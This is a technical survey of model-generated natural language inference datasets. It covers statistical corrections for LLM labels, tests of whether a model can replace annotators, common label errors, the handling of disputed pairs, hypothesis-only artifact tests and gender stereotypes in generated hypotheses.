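*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that fits this result: the human sample can shrink by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and people's. In the example R² is 0.26, which matches the 26% drop from 405 to 300. The 384 pairs per label needed for a 3-point margin would likewise fall to about 284. Halving that sample would require a correlation of roughly 0.7 on whether each label is right, which is hard to achieve when most labels are right and the few errors are subtle.

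*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) is similarly cautious and describes the practical gains as often small or negligible. It adds that more model labels can make an estimate worse when the model is reliable on some kinds of data and poor on others. HEntailment's judge was uneven in this way, so a dataset builder should apply the correction within each label and source where the human sample is large enough. For most NLI projects, the method is probably more useful for preventing anyone from publishing the judge's uncorrected figure than for saving reading.

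### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A builder might instead want a model to do all the labelling after one trial with people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that decision. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the model, item by item, on how well each matches the remaining people. The model passes if it does about as well as at least half of the people, with a margin in its favour because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 against crowd workers and 0.2 against experts.

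For example, suppose that on 100 pairs the model matches the others better than Anna does on 8, worse on 12, and equally well on 80. The model is at least as good as Anna on 88% of pairs, and she is at least as good as the model on 92%. The gap of 4 points is inside the 10-point margin, but 100 pairs are too few to be sure that the true gap is too (the p-value is about 0.09). With the same proportions on 300 pairs, the p-value falls to about 0.01, and the model would count as a match for Anna. The test repeats this for each person and corrects for multiple comparisons.

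Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but results differed between datasets and between questions within a dataset.

This test compares the model with individual annotators, so the same people must label many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced NLI data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. In the test's standard setting, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

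One of their 20 datasets was ChaosNLI, which has many human labels for each NLI pair. Human agreement on it was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Replacing one label in three with a model's gave an alpha between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on the model. The drop in agreement that the test allows grows as human agreement falls, and at 0.28 it is about 0.07, so even the weakest model's average was within it. When people disagree this much, a model can do as well as another annotator without being very reliable. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model answering at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1.

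Both tests take the human labels as the standard, so they miss any mistake that the model shares with the people, as Omar and colleagues point out. Passing on human-written pairs also does not show how well a model labels pairs from a particular generator. The builder therefore has to run the trial on a sample of the new dataset that people have labelled, and repeat it when the generator or the prompt changes.

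## Which labels tend to be wrong, and why

A check may show that 16 entailments in 100 are wrong, but the builder also needs to know what is wrong with them to fix the prompt. Most bad labels fall into four kinds, and which kind is most common depends largely on how the builder made the pairs. On many other pairs, people disagree because two labels are defensible, and these pairs need different treatment.

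### Four kinds of mistake

An entailment label is wrong if the premise doesn't guarantee the hypothesis. In one WANLI pair, the premise is that the original draft of a treaty had a clause banning all weapons of mass destruction, and the hypothesis is that the final version dropped the clause. One of the two workers labelled the pair entailment and the other neutral. Neutral is safer because the final treaty could have kept the clause, even though the word "original" suggests a later change.

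A hypothesis labeled neutral may actually follow from its premise or contradict it. In one of GNLI's story premises, Cinderella's stepfamily treats her badly but she goes on being kind and helpful. The generator wrote "Cinderella was very kind to everyone" and called it neutral. Most readers would probably say it follows, though a strict reader could object that "everyone" goes too far. A possible contradiction appears in the human-written part of *Math Natural Language Inference*, where one premise says that a paper considers the problem of relating two mathematical structures, and the hypothesis says that they cannot be related. The mathematicians who judged this pair split between neutral and contradiction.

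A contradiction label is wrong if both sentences could be true together. For the premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, Llama-2 wrote "A couple is having a picnic in a park". This conflicts with the premise only if the couple are the two hikers. GPT-4's "Two women are swimming in a pool" is safer because it keeps the same subjects and changes what they are doing. Proebsting and Poliak present both sentences as ordinary examples and accepted 98% of the Llama contradictions they checked, so they seem to have judged such pairs leniently.

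Some pairs are too vague to label. One mathematical premise begins "Both of them generalise the concept of algebra" but doesn't show what "them" refers to. Another premise says that the writers worked through "numerous examples", and its hypothesis says "two examples". The mathematicians took "numerous" to include two, but the language models they tested did not. People wrote both pairs, but generated text has the same problem with pronouns. When WANLI's workers revised GPT-3's text, 20.6% of the changes to hypotheses altered the pronouns, often to make clear who or what the sentence was about.

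### The weakest label depends on the design

| How the builders made the pairs | Weakest label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models followed SNLI's instructions for photo captions | Entailment | Checkers accepted 62–84% of entailments and 90–99% of neutral pairs |
| GPT-3 continued patterns from MultiNLI (WANLI) | Contradiction | Only 15% of the final labels are contradictions |
| GPT-4 wrote from a one-line prompt about mathematics | Neutral | GPT-4 later confirmed 59% of its neutral pairs and 97% of the rest |
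| Rules edited entailments (HEntailment) | Contradiction | Two annotators accepted 63% and 81% |

The result for captions has a plausible logical explanation. In an entailment, the premise has to guarantee every part of the hypothesis. A neutral hypothesis needs only one part that the premise leaves open, and a contradiction only one part that conflicts with the premise. If a model adds a detail the premise doesn't guarantee, an entailment label becomes wrong, but the other two labels usually stay correct. GPT-4 used the word "outdoors" in 8,182 hypotheses, nearly all of them entailments, and some captions presumably don't say where the scene takes place. Proebsting and Poliak did not sort the entailments they rejected, so this explanation is untested on their data.

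WANLI's shortage of contradictions comes from the generator, since the seeds and the filtered pairs were balanced. After workers reviewed the pairs, the dataset had 40,369 entailments, 51,374 neutral pairs and 16,142 contradictions. If about a third of the 118,724 pairs they saw were meant as contradictions, at most 41% of those were labeled contradictions. Liu and colleagues think GPT-3 had trouble imitating contradictions because it was trained on text in which one sentence mostly agrees with the next. They also noticed that it copied simple transformations more reliably than abstract reasoning patterns.

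A classifier trained on such data may predict contradiction too rarely because it has few examples to learn from. The dataset's builder can discard pairs until the labels are equally common, which would leave about 46,000 of the 103,000 pairs in WANLI's training set, or keep every pair and give each contradiction about three times the weight of a neutral pair during training. It is better to generate more candidates for the scarce label before paying people to read them. GNLI's labels were balanced and stayed so after human checking. Of the 490 pairs with a majority label from Hosseini and colleagues' annotators, 155 (32%) are contradictions.

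### GPT-4's neutral pairs about mathematics

*Math Natural Language Inference* is the clearest case of weak neutral labels. Its premises come from abstracts in a journal of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The researchers picked 432 sentences of moderate length with little notation. For 31 of them, three team members each wrote one hypothesis per label, which gave 279 human-written pairs. The writers tried to make pairs that people could judge without knowing what the mathematical terms mean. GPT-4 wrote another 1,157 pairs from the selected sentences.

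The mathematicians on the team checked 89 of GPT-4's pairs and agreed with each other on 80. At least one of them agreed with GPT-4's intended label on 74 pairs (83%), and all of them did on 65 (73%). The paper doesn't split these figures by label, so the evidence about neutral pairs comes from language models, which labelled the same 89 pairs.

| Labeller | Entailments confirmed | Contradictions confirmed | Neutral pairs confirmed | Neutral pairs called entailments |
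|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 96.7% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 53.3% | 24.1% | 75.9% |

The 41.4% is 12 pairs out of 29, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. The direction of the errors is more convincing than the exact figure. Five newer open models also did worst on the neutral pairs, and the best of the nine confirmed only 69% of them.

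GPT-4's labeling errors suggest that many of the neutral hypotheses it wrote are close to following from their premises. The models also struggled with neutral pairs in the human-written set, but there GPT-4 called 20.4% of them contradictions and 10.8% entailments. It never called its own neutral pairs contradictions. One likely reason its neutral hypotheses are so close to entailments, besides the undefined labels, is that the prompt did not ask the model to ignore its knowledge of the subject. A true statement about a mathematical concept often follows from the concept's definition, so a reader who knows the definition can fairly call it an entailment.

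### When two labels are defensible

Researchers use the term "human label variation" for cases where careful people choose different labels for good reasons. WANLI has many such pairs. In one, workers disagreed about whether "almost half" means half. In another, the premise calls it a shame that the world "has to suffer the pain of such unnecessary war", and the hypothesis is "The world does not have to suffer such pain". One worker chose entailment, since an unnecessary war need not happen. The other chose contradiction, since the premise says the world has to suffer. Both read the sentences correctly, but they understood "has to" differently.

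Liu and colleagues relabelled 80 disputed pairs themselves, and all three labels appeared among the four answers for 12% of the pairs. They concluded that most disputes reflect real ambiguity rather than carelessness.

Whether a label is wrong also depends on the definition of entailment. Under WANLI's guidelines, common sense can override a literal reading when it gives a much stronger interpretation. Under these guidelines, "When I was young, I was obsessed with the supernatural" implies that the speaker no longer is. WANLI also labels it an entailment that a woman braked *to* stop the car, when the premise is only that she braked and the car stopped. Under HEntailment's rule that unstated details are neutral, this label would be wrong.

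*Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests language models on legal reasoning, relabelled legal pairs under a stricter definition that ruled out any entailment needing an unstated assumption. This moved 71 pairs from entailment to neutral and 14 the other way. The earlier labels reflected a looser definition, not carelessness. A dataset builder therefore has to write the rules for background knowledge, common sense and pronouns before counting errors, and give the same rules to the generator and the checkers.

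### VARIERR: asking people for their reasons

Even with clear rules, a checker who picks an unexpected label may have made a mistake or read the pair differently. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by asking annotators to explain their labels. It used 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset that has 100 crowd workers' labels for each pair and focuses on pairs that had divided earlier annotators. Four annotators, including one of the researchers, gave every label they thought fitted and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

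A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation. By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels in the first round were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised agreement among the annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained.

In one premise, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". In the hypothesis, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the price in the premise is in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation. The right label is neutral because the premise gives a low price but no maximum.

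In another premise, a man called Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose entailment. One of them also chose neutral, because "his" could mean another man, and maintained that both explanations were valid. Both labels are valid for this pair.

This test relies on people being willing to admit mistakes. A stricter version accepts a label only if at least two of the other three annotators approve an explanation for it, which leaves 642 labels and raises alpha to 0.69. The choice of test matters most for neutral labels. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed one test or the other, 92 failed only because colleagues rejected them. The stricter test can also preserve a mistake. For the $5 preprints, it keeps the contradiction label that its own author had withdrawn, because two colleagues accepted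 it.

The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 pairs, or 20 minutes per pair for all annotators combined. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether faster methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 for a perfect order and 14.7 for a random one.

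| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence of a small classifier during training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, scoring the annotators' explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Few votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Few colleagues approved the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

Four trained annotators were better at finding label errors than 100 crowd workers. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the trained annotators among the labels ranked most likely to be wrong, which a dataset builder would check first, but it was given explanations written by people.

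### EVADE: having a model do both steps

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) used models instead of people in both rounds. They gave the same 500 pairs to four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, and asked each for every distinct explanation of why a label might be right. The prompt allowed a model to give no explanation for a label it thought was false. Each model then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if every explanation for it scored below a threshold.

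Three of the four models justified all three labels for every pair. The fourth justified an average of 2.87 labels per pair, compared with 1.76 for people. A fluent explanation from a model is therefore almost no evidence that a label is defensible. The models rejected few labels when they scored each explanation alone, but they were more selective when they could compare it with others for the same pair.

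EVADE was weak at finding the errors that VARIERR's annotators had admitted. Its average precision ranged from 13.6 to 26.8, and most settings scored below the small classifier's 22.8. The best result came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama when it could see the explanations from all four models. The two smallest models performed close to random.

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found that removing the labels their models rejected gave better training data than removing the ones people had withdrawn. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and then on the 500 pairs, and compared its predictions on 550 other ChaosNLI pairs with the crowd's answers. Its weighted F1 was 0.625 with all the annotators' labels, 0.613 without the labels people had withdrawn, and between 0.629 and 0.676 without the ones models rejected. BERT showed the same pattern.

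The gain is consistent, but it is measured against what 100 crowd workers answered, mistakes included, so it doesn't show that the models are better at spotting errors. The classifier's probabilities also matched the spread of those answers slightly worse in nearly every case. EVADE may be useful for pruning training data, but for a test set the low average precision matters more, and people still need to read the disputed pairs.

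### What to do with disputed pairs

Dropping disputed pairs is the simplest choice, and it is the right one for pairs with broken sentences. Raters for *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* could mark a pair invalid, and raters for Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could flag one as ambiguous, ungrammatical or dependent on outside knowledge. With these flags, dataset builders can discard unusable pairs and keep difficult ones. Dropping every disputed pair leaves an easier dataset, as with GNLI's unanimous pairs, and would probably remove a larger share of neutral pairs than of others, because people agree on those least.

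Using model disagreement to choose which pairs to reconsider is worse. The mathematicians reviewed a pair in their human-written set if at least four of five models disagreed with its label, and dropped the pair if they found it controversial. They did not do this for pairs that the models got right, so the filter can only raise those models' scores.

A majority vote keeps more pairs, but it needs at least three labels for each and hides how close the vote was. The result can also change with the choice of labellers. For one of VARIERR's pairs, 100 crowd workers gave 72 votes to entailment, 25 to neutral and 3 to contradiction. Five labellers drawn from that crowd would give a majority to entailment about 86% of the time and to neutral about 10% of the time.

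When its two workers disagree on a pair, WANLI picks one of their labels at random, so it needs no third annotator. This works reasonably well for training, because over many similar pairs each label appears about as often as people choose it. It works poorly for a test set, because a classifier that gives the other defensible label is marked wrong. WANLI's kappa of 0.60 implies that the two workers disagreed on roughly a quarter of the unrevised pairs, so the labels of those pairs were picked at random.

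The remaining option is to keep all the labels. A classifier can then learn that a pair is 72% entailment and 25% neutral instead of learning a single label. Estimating these proportions precisely requires many labels per pair, and most existing benchmarks use a single label, so Liu and colleagues did too.

Scores that measure how closely a model matches the spread of crowd labels can also mislead. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, BERT matched that spread better when trained to give each label a probability of a third than when trained on the annotators' own labels (a distance of 0.118 against 0.170, where zero is a perfect match). But its weighted F1 was lower, at 0.45 against 0.58, so anyone using such data should report both measures.

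Publishing each checker's label costs nothing extra once the checks are done and lets later users choose among these methods. For a test set, the safest course is to score models on the pairs with one clear label and report the disputed pairs separately, accepting for those any label whose explanation was still judged valid on a second reading.

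## Word cues and stereotypes in model-written hypotheses

A dataset can contain annotation artifacts even if its individual labels pass every check. Proebsting and Poliak looked for artifacts in the hypotheses that three models wrote from SNLI's instructions. For all three models, the labels were far easier to predict from the hypotheses alone than they were for the crowd's hypotheses.

### The hypothesis-only test

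To run the test, the builder trains a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, then scores it on hypotheses held back from training. If the classifier does better than guessing, the wording of the hypotheses contains clues to the label.

The balance of labels affects the score a good deal. When Keinan and Tsarfaty compared HEntailment, their Hebrew dataset, with the two translated ones, they used equal numbers of each label, so guessing scores 33.3%. With unbalanced labels, the baseline is the share of the most common one. A score of 50% on WANLI means very little, because a classifier that always answers "neutral" is right 48% of the time.

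Keinan and Tsarfaty also trained on the same number of hypotheses from each dataset, 1,900 per label, because a classifier trained on more examples finds more cues. They used two classifiers. Logistic regression on word counts can use only individual words. E5, a stronger multilingual neural network, can also use phrasing and word order, so a low score from E5 is better evidence that a dataset is free of these cues. Each test set had 708 hypotheses, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way.

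All the hypotheses for one premise should go in either the training data or the test data, not both, and the same is true of paraphrases. This matters most for datasets like HEntailment, where many contradictions differ from an entailment by one detail.

### Finding the give-away words

The test shows that the labels leak, but it does not identify the words responsible. Poliak and colleagues find those words with p(label | word), the share of a word's appearances that carry a given label.

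The word "swimming" appears in 16,281 of the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote. About 14,980 of these are contradictions, so p is 0.92, compared with about 0.33 for a word unrelated to the label. About a third of the 44,543 contradictions GPT-4 wrote for the training set contain "swimming". Someone who answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared and "neutral" otherwise would get about 44% of the pairs right without reading the premises.

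A word that strongly predicts a label matters little if it is rare. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, a hypothesis containing "Humans" has a 0.95 probability of being labeled entailment, but the word appears in only 128 of 133,629 hypotheses. They therefore list every word that predicts a label with a probability of at least 0.8 and rank them by frequency.

Rare words can also pass the threshold by luck. If a word is unrelated to the labels and appears ten times, the chance that eight or more appearances fall under the same label is about 1%, so a vocabulary with a thousand such words would produce about ten false alarms. One of the entailment words listed for SNLI, "consuming", appears ten times. The top words in the model-written sets appear thousands of times, so they can't have passed by luck.

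### What the test found in model-written SNLI

Proebsting and Poliak trained two kinds of classifier on each of the four datasets, then tested every classifier on all four. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from individual words and ignores their order. BERT, a small neural language model, takes the whole sentence into account. The table, from the 2024 version of their study, gives BERT's accuracy, with Naive Bayes's in brackets. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

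| Trained on | SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (crowd workers) | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.70 (0.67) | 0.65 (0.64) | 0.88 (0.82) |
| Llama-2 70b | 0.58 (0.49) | 0.91 (0.85) | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.81 (0.77) |
| Mistral 7b | 0.51 (0.45) | 0.77 (0.61) | 0.86 (0.80) | 0.72 (0.64) |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (0.51) | 0.73 (0.69) | 0.68 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.92) |

Given only the hypotheses, without their premises, BERT picked the right label for 86% to 96% of them on the three model-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI. Even Naive Bayes, which only counts words, reached 92% on GPT-4's hypotheses.

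The classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (0.88) than on SNLI's own (0.72), so GPT-4 seems to use the same cues as the crowd workers, but more consistently. This may be because GPT-4 and the crowd workers read the same instructions, with the same example about two dogs. GPT-4 may also have learned SNLI's style from its training data, or this kind of instruction may lead any writer to the same solutions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

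The cues also carry over between models. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses scored between 0.68 and 0.81 on another's, but only 0.51 to 0.65 on SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models may share biases. But the low scores on SNLI are weak evidence for this, because SNLI is hard for any classifier to predict, including the one trained on it. The SNLI-trained classifier scored 0.70 on Llama's hypotheses and 0.65 on Mistral's, almost as high as the GPT-4-trained one (0.73 and 0.68). The crowd's cues therefore seem to overlap with the models' about as much as the models' cues do with each other. Mixing hypotheses from two models in one dataset would only partly dilute the cues.

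Proebsting and Poliak also tested a Naive Bayes classifier that saw only a few words. They chose the words with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a word's spread across the three labels departs from chance. With the ten top-ranked words, the classifier passed 60% accuracy on each of the three model-written sets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

The capitalized word "The" appears in 38,491 of Mistral's hypotheses, 81% of them contradictions, and "There" appears in 16,707, 99% of them entailments. A rule based on only these two words, answering "contradiction" for "The", "entailment" for "There" and "neutral" for everything else, would be right on at least about 63% of Mistral's pairs.

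When Proebsting and Poliak checked the labels by hand, GPT-4's were the most accurate of the three models, but its hypotheses were also the most predictable. Mistral had the least accurate labels and the least predictable hypotheses. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the link is plausible. A writer who always makes the premise vaguer for an entailment and always picks an impossible activity for a contradiction will rarely get a label wrong, but the hypotheses will be easy to predict. Accurate labels are therefore no reason to skip the hypothesis-only test.

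### Why models leave so many cues

Some of the give-away words, such as "There", probably come from the examples in the prompt. In Mistral's data, "The", "sitting" and "couch" point to contradiction, and all three appear in the prompt's example of a contradiction. In Llama's data, "catch" points to neutral, and it appears in the prompt's neutral example. Proebsting and Poliak also count "Someone", which appears 4,092 times in Llama's data, always in neutral hypotheses, but this match is looser because the prompt contains only "Some".

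Copying can't explain "swimming", which isn't in the prompt. A better explanation is that swimming contradicts nearly every SNLI caption, since the captions mostly describe people doing things, often outdoors, that they couldn't do while swimming in a pool. GPT-4's other common choices, such as reading a book, cooking, sleeping or being in a library, also contradict most captions. Llama often replaced the scene with a celebrity signing autographs.

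Some of the crowd workers' shortcuts were just as predictable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* found that in human-written data, the word pairs "nobody is" and "nobody has" appeared only in contradictions.

The models' neutral hypotheses resemble the crowd's, which often add a detail or a purpose. In GPT-4's hypotheses, words that give away the neutral label include "enjoying", "practicing", "friends" and "team", as well as "to" and "for", which often introduce a purpose. Mistral often used words of uncertainty, and its hypotheses containing "may" or "could" were neutral 98% of the time.

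The number of writers also matters, because a dataset written by one model reflects a single set of habits rather than the varied habits of SNLI's many writers. The crowd's most common give-away word for contradiction, "sleeping", appears in 1,747 hypotheses in the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used. "Swimming" appears more than nine times as often in GPT-4's equally large dataset.

### Datasets with weaker cues

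Some model-written datasets give away their labels less. In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote both sentences of each pair by continuing patterns, and people set the labels. To run the test on WANLI, Liu and colleagues balanced the labels, cut MultiNLI to the same size, and trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on each dataset. It scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. HEntailment also scored low on Keinan and Tsarfaty's test, with 0.407 for logistic regression and 0.424 for E5.

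These figures aren't directly comparable with Proebsting and Poliak's. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran the test with 12 classifiers and kept the natural mix of labels. Their results show how much the set-up matters. In the table, accuracy and guessing are percentages, and each pair of rows uses the same classifier and set-up.

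| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Guessing | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 72 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-4's version of SNLI | BERT | 96 | 33 | 63 |
| MultiNLI, cut and balanced | fastText | 49.6 | 33.3 | 16.3 |
| WANLI, balanced | fastText | 41.6 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| MultiNLI | Flan-T5 large | 61.5 | 35.4 | 26.1 |
| WANLI | Flan-T5 large | 55.7 | 48.3 | 7.4 |
| HebNLI, translated from MultiNLI | E5 | 57.8 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
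| HEntailment | E5 | 42.4 | 33.3 | 9.1 |

Classifiers score 41.6% on WANLI in one set-up and 55.7% in another, but both beat guessing by about 8 points. On MultiNLI, the margin over guessing rises from 16 to 26 points with a stronger classifier and more data. Comparisons are therefore reliable only within one experiment. Keinan and Tsarfaty note that HEntailment's scores are well below the 0.72 for SNLI, but the SNLI classifier had about 23 times as many training examples as theirs. Their comparison with HebNLI is sound because both datasets went through the same test. It also shows that the cues in crowd workers' writing survive translation into Hebrew.

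The other translated dataset, LCHAIM, scored 0.435 with logistic regression and 0.466 with E5. The gaps between LCHAIM and HEntailment could be due to chance, so there is evidence that HEntailment is cleaner than HebNLI, but not that it is cleaner than LCHAIM. HEntailment also leaks a little information about the labels, since both of its scores are above guessing by more than the margin of error.

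HEntailment's low scores follow from how Keinan and Tsarfaty built it. Its neutral hypotheses were written for other documents, where most were entailments, so nobody wrote them to sound neutral. Its contradictions are entailments with one detail changed, so they share nearly all their words with entailments. WANLI's lower score may come from using a different set of examples in each GPT-3 prompt, from having people set the final labels, or from the filter that kept difficult pairs, which probably removed many that a classifier could guess. Liu and colleagues didn't test these steps separately.

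WANLI still has word cues. "Not" and "no" are tied to particular labels in both WANLI and MultiNLI, but most of WANLI's other cues, such as "second" and "was", differ from MultiNLI's and are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues think these may come from the slightly different prompt wording and examples for each label.

The premises in WANLI also help predict the labels. A classifier trained on the premises alone scored 42.9%, slightly more than one trained on the hypotheses alone. This can't happen in MultiNLI, because each premise appears once with each label. Datasets in which a model generates both sentences should be tested on both.

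*SEA-NLI*, the GPT-5.2 dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. This evidence is weak because the researchers gave the hypotheses to two instruction-tuned language models and don't describe training them on the hypotheses. Without that training, a model can't learn which words go with which label in this dataset. The scores are weighted F1, and a model that always gave the same answer would get about 17% on a balanced set, so answers that lean heavily towards one label could produce the low figures.

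*SEA-NLI* also tried a rule that compares the lengths of a premise's three hypotheses and labels the longest as entailment, the middle one as contradiction and the shortest as neutral. The rule scored 51.0% on GPT-5.2's hypotheses before filtering, even though the prompt limited differences in length, and 39.0% on the standard portion of the final dataset. A trained classifier would probably have learned some of this pattern.

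### What a leaky dataset does to a classifier

A high score on the hypothesis-only test shows that a classifier could ignore the premises, but one trained on both sentences may still use them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person who is taught a task with examples that allow cheating but may still learn to do it properly if all the information is there.

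To test this, they took SNLI examples that a classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, or that a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly from both sentences. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that places the girl in a lush green field. In the new premise she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A classifier that relies on the hypothesis would still predict contradiction. One of the researchers wrote the new premises, and the other labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.78).

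The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier, trained on both sentences of ordinary SNLI pairs, for each change of label. Each figure comes from 50 examples.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 0.90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 0.78 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 0.78 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 0.76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 0.76 |
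| Neutral | Entailment | 0.42 |

RoBERTa's average accuracy on the edited examples is 0.73. A classifier that ignored the premises would have got nearly all of them wrong, so RoBERTa clearly uses the premises. A word-counting classifier given both sentences scored only 16%, which suggests that the edits didn't add new word cues that RoBERTa could have relied on instead. Srikanth and Rudinger tested another 300 examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and found accuracies of 0.75 and 0.76. They call a strong hypothesis-only score an "agnostic warning sign", meaning it may indicate a problem but doesn't prove that one exists.

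Their results are less reassuring than the paper's title. RoBERTa scored 0.91 on ordinary SNLI test pairs, 18 points higher than on the edited ones. It did worst when the edit turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailment, getting only 21 of 50 correct. Neutral hypotheses tend to add details and purposes, and the classifier usually didn't answer "entailment" even when the new premise confirmed these details. A tool that checks summaries against their sources would, if it made this mistake, reject detailed sentences that the source supports.

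Elazar and colleagues ran a larger test that required no rewriting. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which nearly always makes the correct label neutral. They then counted how often a classifier changed its answer on pairs it had originally called entailment or contradiction. Classifiers trained on MultiNLI changed their answer for 47% to 82% of these pairs, depending on the model, so they often kept an answer that no longer had any basis. Classifiers trained on WANLI changed theirs for 98% or more.

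This fits the view that classifiers trained on data with weaker cues use the premise, but the comparison has two weaknesses. MultiNLI has no unrelated neutral pairs, so a classifier trained on it may read the new premise and still answer "contradiction", as models trained on its Hebrew translation often did with sentences from other documents. Almost half of WANLI's pairs are neutral, so "neutral" is a natural answer to anything unfamiliar. The link also failed on three question-answering datasets, where classifiers given partial input scored far above guessing, yet classifiers trained on the full input changed their answers in more than 95% of cases when the passage was replaced.

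Large language models can have the same problem when a prompt contains MultiNLI examples. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 53.7% on MultiNLI and changed its answer for 92.9% of the swapped premises. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its answer for only 62.0% of them. Elazar and colleagues say GPT-3 may have memorized parts of the benchmark.

None of these experiments used data in which the hypothesis alone reveals the label as often as it does in GPT-4's version of SNLI. On the original SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier fails on 28% of pairs. If the same rate holds in a training set of 133,629 pairs, a classifier can learn from about 37,000 of them that the hypothesis is not enough. On GPT-4's pairs the failure rate is 4%, which leaves only about 5,300. Proebsting and Poliak say they don't know how far these biases harm classifiers trained on the data. Training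 one on GPT-4's pairs and scoring it on Srikanth and Rudinger's edited examples would be an easy way to find out.

For a test set, it matters less whether classifiers use the cues. If a classifier can reach 96% without the premises, a model's score of 95% is almost no evidence that it can do inference, even if it used every premise.

A dataset with a low hypothesis-only score can still contain cues, because some cues involve both sentences. Before *SEA-NLI* was filtered, a rule that ranked each premise's three hypotheses by how many words they shared with the premise, and labelled the highest an entailment, scored 57.0%. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this pattern. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared how similar the premise and hypothesis are in meaning under each label. In MultiNLI, entailments are the most similar and contradictions the least, with clear gaps between the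 labels. In WANLI, the three labels overlap much more, and neutral pairs and contradictions are nearly indistinguishable.

### Gender, race and age

Word patterns can also carry stereotypes. To find them, Proebsting and Poliak used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log( p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) · p(w₂)) )

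Suppose that in 100,000 hypotheses "woman" appears in 10,000, "oven" in 100, and both in 50. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 10. The actual count is 5 times that, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as chance predicts.

PMI favours rare words. A word that appears three times, each time with "woman", has a ratio of 10 and would rank above "oven". Proebsting and Poliak required at least three joint appearances and marked the associations that passed a significance test. They left out words that already appeared in the premise, so the lists show what the writer added to the caption. The table gives the words that passed the test among the ten most associated with "woman" and the ten most associated with "man".

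| Writer | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | mascara, knits, applies, makeup, knitting | none |
| GPT-4 | bikini, oven, dress, ballroom, cookies, baking, heels | shaving, suit, mowing, beard, tie, frowning |
| Llama-2 70b | lap, makeup, applying, arms, nails, mirror, knitting, sunbathing, flower | shaving, basketball, beard, guitar, golf, stadium, walks |
| Mistral 7b | cradling, baby, flower, her | diving, his, swinging |

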